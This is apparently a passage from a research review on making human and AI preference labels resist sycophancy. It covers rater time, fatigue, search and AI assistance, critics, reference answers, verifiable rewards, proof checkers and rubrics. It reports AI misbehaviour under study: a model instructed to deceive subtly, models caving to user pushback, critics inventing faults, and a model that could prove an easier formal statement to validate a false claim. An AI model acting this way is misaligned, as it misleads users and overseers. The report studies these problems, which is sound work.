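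It also explains why developers can't simply use labelling times to find careless labels. Slow answers can come from careful raters or from difficult items. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on psychological research in which people decide more slowly when their preference is weaker. In the table, a less cautious rater takes longer over the subtle error than the obvious one but gets it right less often. Slow labels in a developer's logs could therefore be less accurate than fast ones, even if every rater would benefit from more time.

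Standard preference datasets don't include response times, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes, so they can't show whether giving raters more time helps. In a dataset that did include them, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time only weakly indicated how strongly people preferred a response.

Individual speeds also vary widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One of the faster annotators was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. A strict minimum time could exclude such a rater, so it is better to judge raters by changes from their usual speed and by their results on planted pairs.

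### Pay and instructions

Paying per comparison penalises careful raters. At $1 per comparison, someone who takes two minutes earns $30 an hour, and someone who takes six earns $10. Hourly pay removes this penalty, and Khan and colleagues used it for their judges.

An accuracy bonus is of limited use when raters lack time. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for each correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for each wrong one, but evaluators could not read a 15-minute passage in three minutes, whatever the bonus. A bonus for accuracy also requires an answer key. Pang and colleagues paid untimed annotators extra for matching the majority, which makes sense when everyone has read the passage. If most raters shared a popular misconception, however, the same scheme would reward them for repeating it.

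Money may be better spent on improving instructions than on giving raters more time. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), 307 people labelled images under clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, with or without a bonus for accuracy. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%. The group with both clear rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, and took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group. They took longer because they were following the rules and trying harder, so the study doesn't show that time alone would have helped. Labelling an image in three seconds is also a very different task from checking a persuasive argument.

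More detailed instructions don't always improve judgements, even when they make people spend longer. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers spent a median of 4.73 minutes scoring a draft against a detailed rubric and 1.92 minutes on a simple comparison, but they were better at identifying the draft with the higher intended quality when they made comparisons. For sycophancy, a short rule such as "check whether the user's claim is true before comparing the responses" may be enough.

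### The cost of written reasons

Asking raters to explain their choice can add little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged how long annotators spent comparing pairs of long responses based on a source document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. Highlighting the passages they liked or disliked and ticking reasons for each brought the total to 455 seconds, or 9% more. The researchers suggest the increase was small because annotators already had to read closely and work out their reasons to make the comparison.

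By contrast, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that judgements took about 57 seconds on average, and that having evaluators talk through their reasoning afterwards added 275 to 309 seconds. Highlighting a sentence therefore seems much more practical than recording a full explanation. The 57 seconds exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which is sensible for measuring activity on the page. But a developer who pays only for active time might not pay raters for reading quietly or checking a source elsewhere.

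Neither study measured whether giving reasons made the labels more accurate. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had to write reasons too, and many were still fooled. One approved a wrong answer because of supporting statistics that the model had made up. Raters should therefore quote the source that settles the question, not just the response they prefer. If a rater quotes only the response, a reviewer can see that they may not have checked anything.

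Asking raters for reasons also helps to screen them without an answer key. Khan and colleagues removed nine of their 30 judges for poor explanations or low agreement with the others. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. Screening by agreement, like majority voting, would work less well where most raters share a misconception.

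### Fatigue

More time per item can mean longer shifts, and tired raters may stop using the extra time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last.

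Speed doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement. The students did get faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But they sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

Repetition was a better warning sign. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Agreement was much higher when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another (0.98) than when they labelled it more than a day apart (0.65). This doesn't prove that labelling at the same time is better, because the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and the later batches were spread over more days and overlapped with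 deadlines and tests.

For preference labels, the equivalent warning sign is a rater who keeps choosing the response on the same side of the screen. If the responses are assigned to sides at random, even a perfect rater will produce runs averaging about two choices. An average of three or four would be a good reason to check that rater's recent work.

Fatigue could also increase approval bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally, and predicts that this preference grows with exposure to distressing material. This hypothesis has no results yet, but if it is right, longer shifts on emotional conversations could make labels more sycophantic even as longer checks reduce detection error. Developers can test this by placing similar mixed pairs early and late in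 a shift, and by rotating raters between distressing and ordinary conversations.

### Setting the time

The time for an item should depend on what the rater has to read and check. A rough estimate in minutes is

$$t = \frac{S/k + R}{v} + c$$

where $S$ is the number of words in the source, $k$ is the number of comparisons the rater makes using that source, $R$ is the number of words in the two responses, $v$ is reading speed in words per minute, and $c$ is the time for checking claims and giving a reason.

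Suppose a rater reads 250 words a minute, the responses in each comparison total 600 words, and checking takes two minutes. A single comparison about the 4,000-word tenancy agreement then takes about 20 minutes. If the rater makes five comparisons about the same agreement, they average less than eight minutes each, because the rater reads the agreement only once. But a rater who misreads the agreement may get all five wrong, so a second rater should check some of them.

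A developer can refine the estimate by randomly assigning different time limits to planted mixed pairs and raising the limit until the agreement win rate stops falling. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the raters probably lack the material or the skill to find the error, or they find it and prefer the agreeable response anyway.

Raters should also be able to say that they couldn't check an item. Wen and colleagues discouraged their evaluators from answering "unsure". That suits an experiment on judgement, but it would push a hurried rater to guess. A developer can then send the unchecked items to someone with more time, a search tool or the relevant training.

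## Giving raters search, code execution and AI assistance

A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat needs some way to find out that it doesn't. Developers can give raters a search engine, passages retrieved in advance, somewhere to run code, or an AI assistant that points out faults. All of these target detection error. With any of them, a rater can handle a mixed pair in four steps:

1. Write the disputed claim as a neutral question, such as "What happens to muscle when a person stops exercising?"
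2. Look up the answer, or run the code.
3. Record the passage or output that settles the question, and mark the user's claim as true, false or unsettled.
4. Choose between the responses.

Recording a verdict before choosing also helps the auditor tell detection errors from approval bias, which better tools won't fix.

### Passages or explanations

An AI assistant can show a rater the evidence or explain its interpretation of it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false, from a dataset whose contributors had tried to write claims that would fool people. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 verdict with an explanation, both, or GPT-3.5 arguments for and against the claim.

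Passages and explanations raised accuracy about equally, from 59% to 73% and 74%. Explanations were much quicker, at 1.0 minute per claim against 2.5. But the averages hide a large difference between the claims GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it got wrong:

| What the rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
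| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Adding the passages didn't reliably fix this, even though these people spent as long on each claim as those who had only the passages. The right-hand column is based on roughly 70 judgements per group, so small differences in it mean little.

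The table also shows when explanations help more than passages. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of claims, expected accuracy is $0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$ with explanations and $0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$ with passages. Explanations therefore give higher accuracy when $p$ is above about 70%. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of these claims, so accuracy was slightly higher with explanations.

Current models are right far more often than GPT-3.5, so explanations should work better than passages on an average claim. But the mixed pairs that matter most contain a persuasive defence of something false, often written by a model similar to the assistant. If the assistant is right on only half of those pairs, these figures give a rater accuracy of 61% with explanations and about 67% with passages.

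### Help with checking real responses

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's responses to users were accurate. All of them could research the sentences online, including the group without AI assistance, so the test measured what an AI fact-checker could add to search.

The researchers tried nine forms of assistance on sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. Only one significantly raised raters' accuracy, from about 69% to 73.3%. It showed raters the fact-checker's search results and a list of verbatim quotations with links, but no reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference.

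Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when the fact-checker was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither search results without selected quotations nor two opposing AI arguments made a significant difference in either case. Finding the relevant sentence on a page and leaving the rater to interpret it seems to have been the useful part of the assistance.

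The team then combined people with the fact-checker, which was 87.7% accurate alone. Letting unassisted raters decide the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving raters the evidence raised it to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the last gain, because the assisted ratings came later and earlier participants could take part again. In a third round, combining the fact-checker with practised, unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy.

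By then the evidence no longer helped. Individual raters' unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Developers who test an aid on new raters should therefore test it again a few months later.

In both experiments, raters judged isolated statements with no user opinion to side with, so the results are about detection error only.

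### What a search can miss

A rater can search and still end up believing the user's false claim. Someone who types "why muscle turns into fat" will probably find pages that use the same phrase, including some that repeat the myth, so the first step is to search with a neutral question. It also helps to search for the main claim in the response that corrects the user, here that the body breaks down muscle protein, since the rater might not think of it unprompted.

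Retrieval can fail even when the rater doesn't choose the search terms. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. A participant who found only a couple of tours in the passages still judged it true.

Raters can also rely on poor sources, probably more often than these studies suggest, because one study used only Wikipedia and the other had an AI look for reputable pages. A rater alone with a search engine may answer a question about turmeric and arthritis from a turmeric seller's website. The labelling instructions should name acceptable sources for each subject, and a second rater should check a sample of the recorded passages.

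Capable people can't answer some questions even with a good search. GPQA, a benchmark from 2023, contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%.

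If each person either knew the answer or guessed at random, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. On mixed pairs of the same difficulty, with two options instead of four, the outsiders would choose the agreeing response 44% of the time and the experts 23%. The real gap might be smaller, because the correcting response can tell an outsider what to look for, or larger, because a persuasive wrong answer can lead an outsider to do worse than guessing. Either way, search is a poor substitute for an expert on questions like these.

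Raters can't settle some claims by searching. A rater can look up whether a landlord may enter without notice, but not whether this landlord did, or whether he meant to intimidate the tenant. A rater who has to produce evidence for every item may cite a general article about bullying landlords, which makes the user's account look better supported than it is. The rater should instead mark such claims as unsettled and judge whether the response treats them that way.

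### Running the code

Suppose a user says that their function identifies leap years correctly because it tests whether the year is divisible by four. One response agrees, while the other says the function fails for most century years, such as 1900. A rater who runs the function on 2023, 2024 and 2028 will see three correct results and may well prefer the response that agrees with the user.

The function is wrong for only three years in every 400. A test of ten randomly chosen years would miss the error about 93% of the time, and a test of a hundred would miss it about 47% of the time. If a program fails on a share $f$ of inputs, the chance that $k$ random tests all pass is $(1-f)^k$. The difficulty of catching rare errors this way is one reason why raters in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted wrong programs despite writing their own tests.

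With a mixed pair, the rater can do better by running the case given in the correcting response. One test with the year 1900 is enough to show which response is right, provided the rater also checks the calendar. If the correcting response doesn't include a case, the rater can ask an AI assistant for an input on which the two responses imply different results.

More thorough tests catch more wrong programs but still miss some. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, so the smaller test sets had been passing wrong programs. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a bug fix that turned every number into a decimal but passed because the relevant tests tried only 4.5. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that 4 of 216 programs that had passed professionally written tests were wrong,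 and it cites a rate of 6.5% from another sample.

Experienced programmers also miss many bugs, even when they can run the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's contractors review programs into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the human reviews being shorter. They also mention that reviewers had gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and that some bugs were hard to see.

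### AI critics and invented faults

An AI critic reads a response and lists its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether such lists help people. They asked some labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and others to criticise those summaries. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time unassisted and 45% of the time when they also saw eight AI critiques.

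The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so the labellers weren't just accepting more criticism of every kind. But the published averages imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

Invented faults became a bigger concern with CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained from the GPT-4 family. Critics that found more real bugs also tended to report more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than it did by itself, and their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they probably wouldn't catch a fault that it missed.

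The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Reviewers agreed in 24% of the cases it flagged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only responses that it had flagged. In about three-quarters of flagged cases, the reviewers saw no serious problem.

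These models are long obsolete, and today's critics are much better at finding real faults. But asking a model to find faults still encourages it to report some, whether or not they are real. When the user is wrong, an invented fault in the response that corrects them can lead raters to prefer the one that agrees. When the user is right, an invented fault in the response that confirms their claim pushes raters towards one that wrongly disagrees. Control pairs in which the user's claim is true would reveal this second problem.

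A critic can also distract raters from what matters. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a feasibility study in which detailed AI critiques covered a lot of evidence but influenced which issues the human supervisors noticed. A rater who is given six comments on structure and tone may never notice the false premise. It therefore makes sense to ask the critic specifically whether each of the two responses accepts a false claim, and to have the rater confirm each fault before counting it.

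### Assistants that share the model's mistakes

An assistant is most useful when it catches errors the rater misses, but it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the response. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

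A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a clear loss in accuracy. In the study, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting deception, checking facts and recognising unsafe plans. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The table gives the accuracy of three-person panels.

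| Assistance | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's partly completed task | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the panels corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Their accuracy in recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. On the factual questions, the assistants had no search tool, which may help explain why accuracy on one dataset fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates.

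The researchers had tried to prevent over-reliance by shuffling Sonnet's candidates and hiding its confidence, but this didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on one about values. Gemini's version was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one dataset it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

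Using an assistant from a different company may not give enough independence either. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If both assistants share a misconception with the model under evaluation, their answers to the rater will confirm the agreeing response.

Raters probably won't notice that this has happened. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. A developer should therefore choose an assistant by its results on planted pairs and ignore which one raters like best. The planted pairs should include some that the assistant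 gets wrong.

### Giving the tools to an AI grader

Developers can also give search and code execution to an AI grader. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses tools to suit a response, runs them, and uses the results to pick the better of two responses.

A GPT-4o grader compared pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. With a one-line instruction, it chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools, and tools added only two points. Human annotators reached 77% when they didn't call a tie. Improving the instructions is therefore worth trying before paying for search.

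The gain was much larger on hard programming problems, where tools raised the detailed-prompt grader's accuracy from 38% to 72%. Without tools, every grader did worse than chance. The correct programs came from an existing dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4, so the graders may have preferred text that resembled their own. Running the code largely overcame this, which suggests that tools can help when a grader shares a bias with the model it is judging.

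Elsewhere the tools did little or caused harm:

- On difficult arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed around 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better than any version with them.
- On simple programs, which the best graders already judged with over 97% accuracy, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.
- On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by less than two points.

Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of the failures. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, sometimes checking facts when it should have preferred the response that refused a harmful request. In 18, the grader was wrong with or without tools. The models are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but a grader can still check the wrong thing. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend, a grader that verifies a date in the response still hasn't checked whether the response wrongly takes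 the user's side.

The study also mainly used pairs on which experts agree, so it offers little guidance on moral and personal disputes, where Chatbot Arena's labels favoured validation most.

### What verified labels did for a reward model

Most of this research measures whether people or graders get an item right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained reward models on the labels. Its annotators could use search engines, leading AI assistants, and specialised models for mathematics or code, but they could not leave the decision to an AI. They had to use a search engine for items that needed fact-checking, and for code they told an AI to run the program and verify it.

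Annotators also received AI-written notes on each comparison. These gave the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what qualities the user probably wanted, and how to judge the item. The researchers compared three versions of the process, each starting from the same reward model, which had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
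| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with the AI's notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

This is the best available evidence that verification improves a reward model and not just the labels. The same annotators worked on a different set of comparisons in each version, but reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by at most 0.6 points. The effect of the full protocol is clearly larger than that difference, but the effect of the notes alone is barely larger. The experiment can't show which tool mattered, because the full protocol introduced search, AI assistants and code execution together.

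The finished reward models also did well on a test in which the worse response has the better style. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.5% on the hardest part, against 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. That is encouraging for mixed pairs in which the agreeing response is polished. However, the gain can't be attributed to the human checks alone, because it came from the whole process, including 26 million comparisons that AI systems had mostly filtered or labelled.

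None of the reported scores measures sycophancy. The AI's notes could encourage it, because annotators had to follow them. If the AI writes in its notes on a personal dispute that the user wants support, a careful annotator will choose the supportive response, regardless of what they find by searching. A developer who copies this protocol should check that the notes for mixed pairs rank correcting a false claim above supporting the user.

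### From better checking to better labels

None of these studies measured the agreement win rate, and better fact-checking doesn't necessarily lower it. Suppose half the claims in a test are true, and a tool raises raters' overall accuracy from 60% to 75%. Accuracy on true claims could have risen from 60% to 90% while accuracy on false claims stayed at 60%, in which case the tool wouldn't help raters with mixed pairs. This is a realistic worry because Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both found that assistance helped most where the model was already right.

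Approval bias limits how much a tool can help, as it does with experts. In the earlier example, half the raters who see an error still choose the sycophantic answer. Reducing the share of missed errors from 40% to 20% would lower that answer's win rate only from 60% to 55%, so the labels would still reward sycophancy.

A direct test would compare raters working without help, with retrieved quotations and with an AI critic. The researchers should report the agreement win rate separately for pairs where the assistant is wrong about the user's claim. Until then, quotations without a verdict are the safest form of AI help for factual claims, because they improved raters' accuracy in the DeepMind study and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong.

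## Checking responses against reference answers

A rater who looks up whether muscle turns into fat does work that the next rater will have to repeat. A developer can instead settle the question once, write down the answer, and check every response against it. There are three ways to use such a reference answer:

- **Show it to a human rater,** who still chooses between the two responses. This removes most detection error but leaves approval bias.
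- **Have an AI grader compare each response with it.** The rater's tastes no longer matter, but wrong references and grading mistakes do. If a share $k$ of references wrongly support the user's claim and the grader errs on a share $g$ of pairs, the agreement win rate is $k(1-g) + (1-k)g$. With $k$ at 5% and $g$ at 8%, that is about 12%.
- **Replace the preference label with a program's verdict.** The program compares a number with the answer key, runs unit tests or checks a proof, and the result becomes the reward. There is no reward model to train.

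Only the first keeps a person in the loop who might notice that the reference is wrong.

### What perfect labels can't fix

Sharma and colleagues tested how much perfect labels could achieve. They told a version of Claude 1.3 to deceive people subtly and had it write 4,096 responses in support of each misconception in their dataset. They then selected the best response, once with the reward model behind Claude 2 and once with an "oracle" that always prefers a truthful response. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, and the oracle did so about 25% of the time.

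The oracle failed when none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. If a model corrects a misconception with probability $p$ each time, the chance that $N$ responses include no correction is $(1-p)^N$. At one correction per thousand responses, that chance is under 2% for $N = 4{,}096$. The model must have corrected the remaining misconceptions extremely rarely, which isn't surprising given that it was instructed to deceive.

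The reward model selected a truthful response for only about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, although one was available for about 75%. It therefore failed to select a truthful response in about two-thirds of the cases where it could have.

The remaining quarter is a rough figure. The hardest group contains about 33 misconceptions, so a quarter is about eight. Claude 2 classified a response as truthful only if it "clearly and undeniably" refuted the claim, so a hedged correction counted as sycophantic. Also, some of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

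Ordinary training has the same limit, even though no developer would start from a model instructed to deceive. If a model corrects a certain false claim once in 5,000 responses, and training samples eight responses per prompt, a correction will appear for about one in 600 prompts containing that claim. For the rest, even perfect labels can't reward a correction, because there is none among the responses. The developer has to supply some corrections first, either by training the model on worked examples that correct the user or by instructing it to put accuracy first when sampling some of the responses.

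### Do verifiable rewards reduce sycophancy elsewhere?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. So far, there is little sign that models trained this way learn to favor correct answers in general and stop deferring to users on questions that no program checks.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, immediately before and after this stage of their training.

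| Behaviour | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer under pushback | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Validates, hedges or accepts the user's framing in personal advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons. Four of the changes are smaller than two points, so verifiable rewards seem to have usually made little difference, though they once coincided with a large increase. The study included no version of either model trained for equally long without verifiable rewards, so it can't show that the rewards caused the increase.

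Other studies of the same models also found no improvement. Blank and colleagues report that OLMo 3's rate of caving to pushback rose to 32% during preference training and stayed about the same through the verifiable-reward stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) told models "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and found that the final version of Tülu 3 still dropped correct answers more often than its base model.

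Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, included five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples or preference data. They gave each model a moral verdict on 240 short scenarios, had a user push back, and recorded which scenarios made it yield most. Knowing the base model's pattern of yielding reduced the remaining error in predicting the pattern of these five models by 33% to 94%. For models also trained on worked examples and preferences, the reduction was at most 15% on similar measures. Reinforcement learning alone seems to preserve much of the base model's pattern.

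These results may arise partly because a mathematics problem with no user opinion in it has no sycophantic answer for the reward to penalise. Yang, Zehr and colleagues also found that their models had reached at least 85% of their final sycophancy scores before any preference or verifiable-reward training, so a better reward has to undo existing habits.

*Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) is a more direct attempt. The researchers took statements from mathematics papers, made a subtly false copy of each, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for answering "True" or "False" correctly. Because some statements were true, the model could not earn full marks by always answering "False".

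On 200 true and 200 false statements that the model had not seen, it learned to tell them apart, but it also became much more suspicious:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls false statements false | 38% | 79% |
| Calls true statements false | 38.5% | 51.5% |

If 80% of the statements users bring are true, only about 28% of this model's rejections would be right. The improvement also barely carried over to a separate test of mathematical sycophancy, where the score rose from 14.6% to 19.5%, which is not a statistically significant difference with 61 problems. The model had learned something about judging statements when asked for a verdict, but there is no clear evidence that it had become more likely to challenge false ones in other situations.

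An obvious next experiment would add a user's guess to problems with known answers, with the guess correct in half of them and wrong in the rest. Rewarding correct answers would then penalise both deferring to the user and automatically contradicting them. Researchers could test whether the model also avoids these behaviours on medical questions or personal disputes, for which the training had no reference answers.

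### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the strongest kind of automatic check. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules. The checker can certify a proof of a million lines, far longer than any rater could read, and a confident tone has no effect on it. A model also can't produce a valid proof by luck, whereas it could guess the one-word verdict that *Euston* rewarded and be right half the time.

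But a checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches what the user meant. Suppose a user says that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational and asks for a proof. This is false, since $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$. A model could formalise the similar but true statement that an irrational number multiplied by a non-zero rational number is irrational. If it proved that statement and told the user they were right, the response would be sycophantic even though the proof was correct and passed the check.

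Some mismatches are harder to spot. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$ is a theorem. A statement whose assumptions contradict each other is also provable, whatever its conclusion. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a reward favours sycophancy despite unit tests or a proof checker, the specification is at fault. If they are right, the developer should fix the formal statement or the tests, and collecting more human preferences won't help.

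A developer can reduce this risk in three steps:

1. Write the formal statement before the model sees the question, so that the model can't choose an easier one.
2. Have a second person translate it back into plain language without seeing the original, and compare the two.
3. Reward the model for proving either the statement or its negation.

The third step deals with sycophancy. For the claim about irrational numbers, the model can earn the reward with the counterexample $\sqrt{2}$ but not by agreeing. The plain-language reply still needs a separate check, because the model could prove the negation and then write that the user was nearly right.

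### Rubrics as stored expertise

Most questions don't have a formal proof or a one-word answer. For these, experts can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. An AI grader can then apply the rubric to any number of responses, which lets the developer reuse the experts' judgement.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 different criteria. A criterion can be worth from −10 to 10 points, with negative points for things a response should avoid.

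For the user who wants to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a rubric might give 10 points for warning about serious bleeding, 4 for suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist about alternatives, and 3 for clear practical advice. It might subtract 10 for calling the combination safe. The agreeing response would earn 3 points for its sensible advice about dose and food but lose 10, for a score of −7. A correction that met all three positive criteria would score 17. A grader with no medical training could reach the same scores because the criteria already contain the pharmacist's knowledge.

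Physicians don't always agree on whether a response meets a criterion, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's original evaluation found 55–75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and the AI grader, GPT-4.1.

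The grader's macro-F1 score, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" judgements, was 0.709 out of a possible 1. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between the physicians themselves. An AI grader can therefore apply a physician's rubric about as consistently as another physician can, but these scores don't show that either is right.

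Clearer, more complete scenarios might reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest depended on the particular case in ways they couldn't predict. For mixed pairs, stating the user's dose, age and other medicines in the prompt still makes sense whenever the right answer depends on them.

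### Errors that rubrics miss

A rubric can only penalise errors that its criteria cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI responses to medical questions, inserted one error into each, and scored both versions with the original expert rubric. The score often stayed the same. In one example, the altered response recommended a hundred times the correct dose. When clinicians reviewed a sample of the pairs, 80% of their judgements were that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

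The researchers also used different kinds of rubrics to score correct and false answers to 490 medical questions. Criteria that named specific facts helped most in telling the two apart. With a detailed rubric, the correct answer to a hard question outscored the false one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Without the fact-checking criteria, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. A criterion such as "is medically accurate" requires the grader to know the facts that the rubric was meant to provide.

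Rubrics can cover sycophancy more easily than most errors, because the user's message already contains the false claim. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics did worst on errors that their writers couldn't anticipate, and that adding criteria for known types of error improved detection. A rubric writer who reads "ibuprofen must be safe because shops sell it without a prescription" knows which mistake a sycophantic response will make. Every rubric for a mixed pair should therefore have one criterion that rewards correcting the claim and another that penalises endorsing it. The extra criteria in the study also flagged some of the original responses, so the developer should test these two criteria on responses to users who are right.

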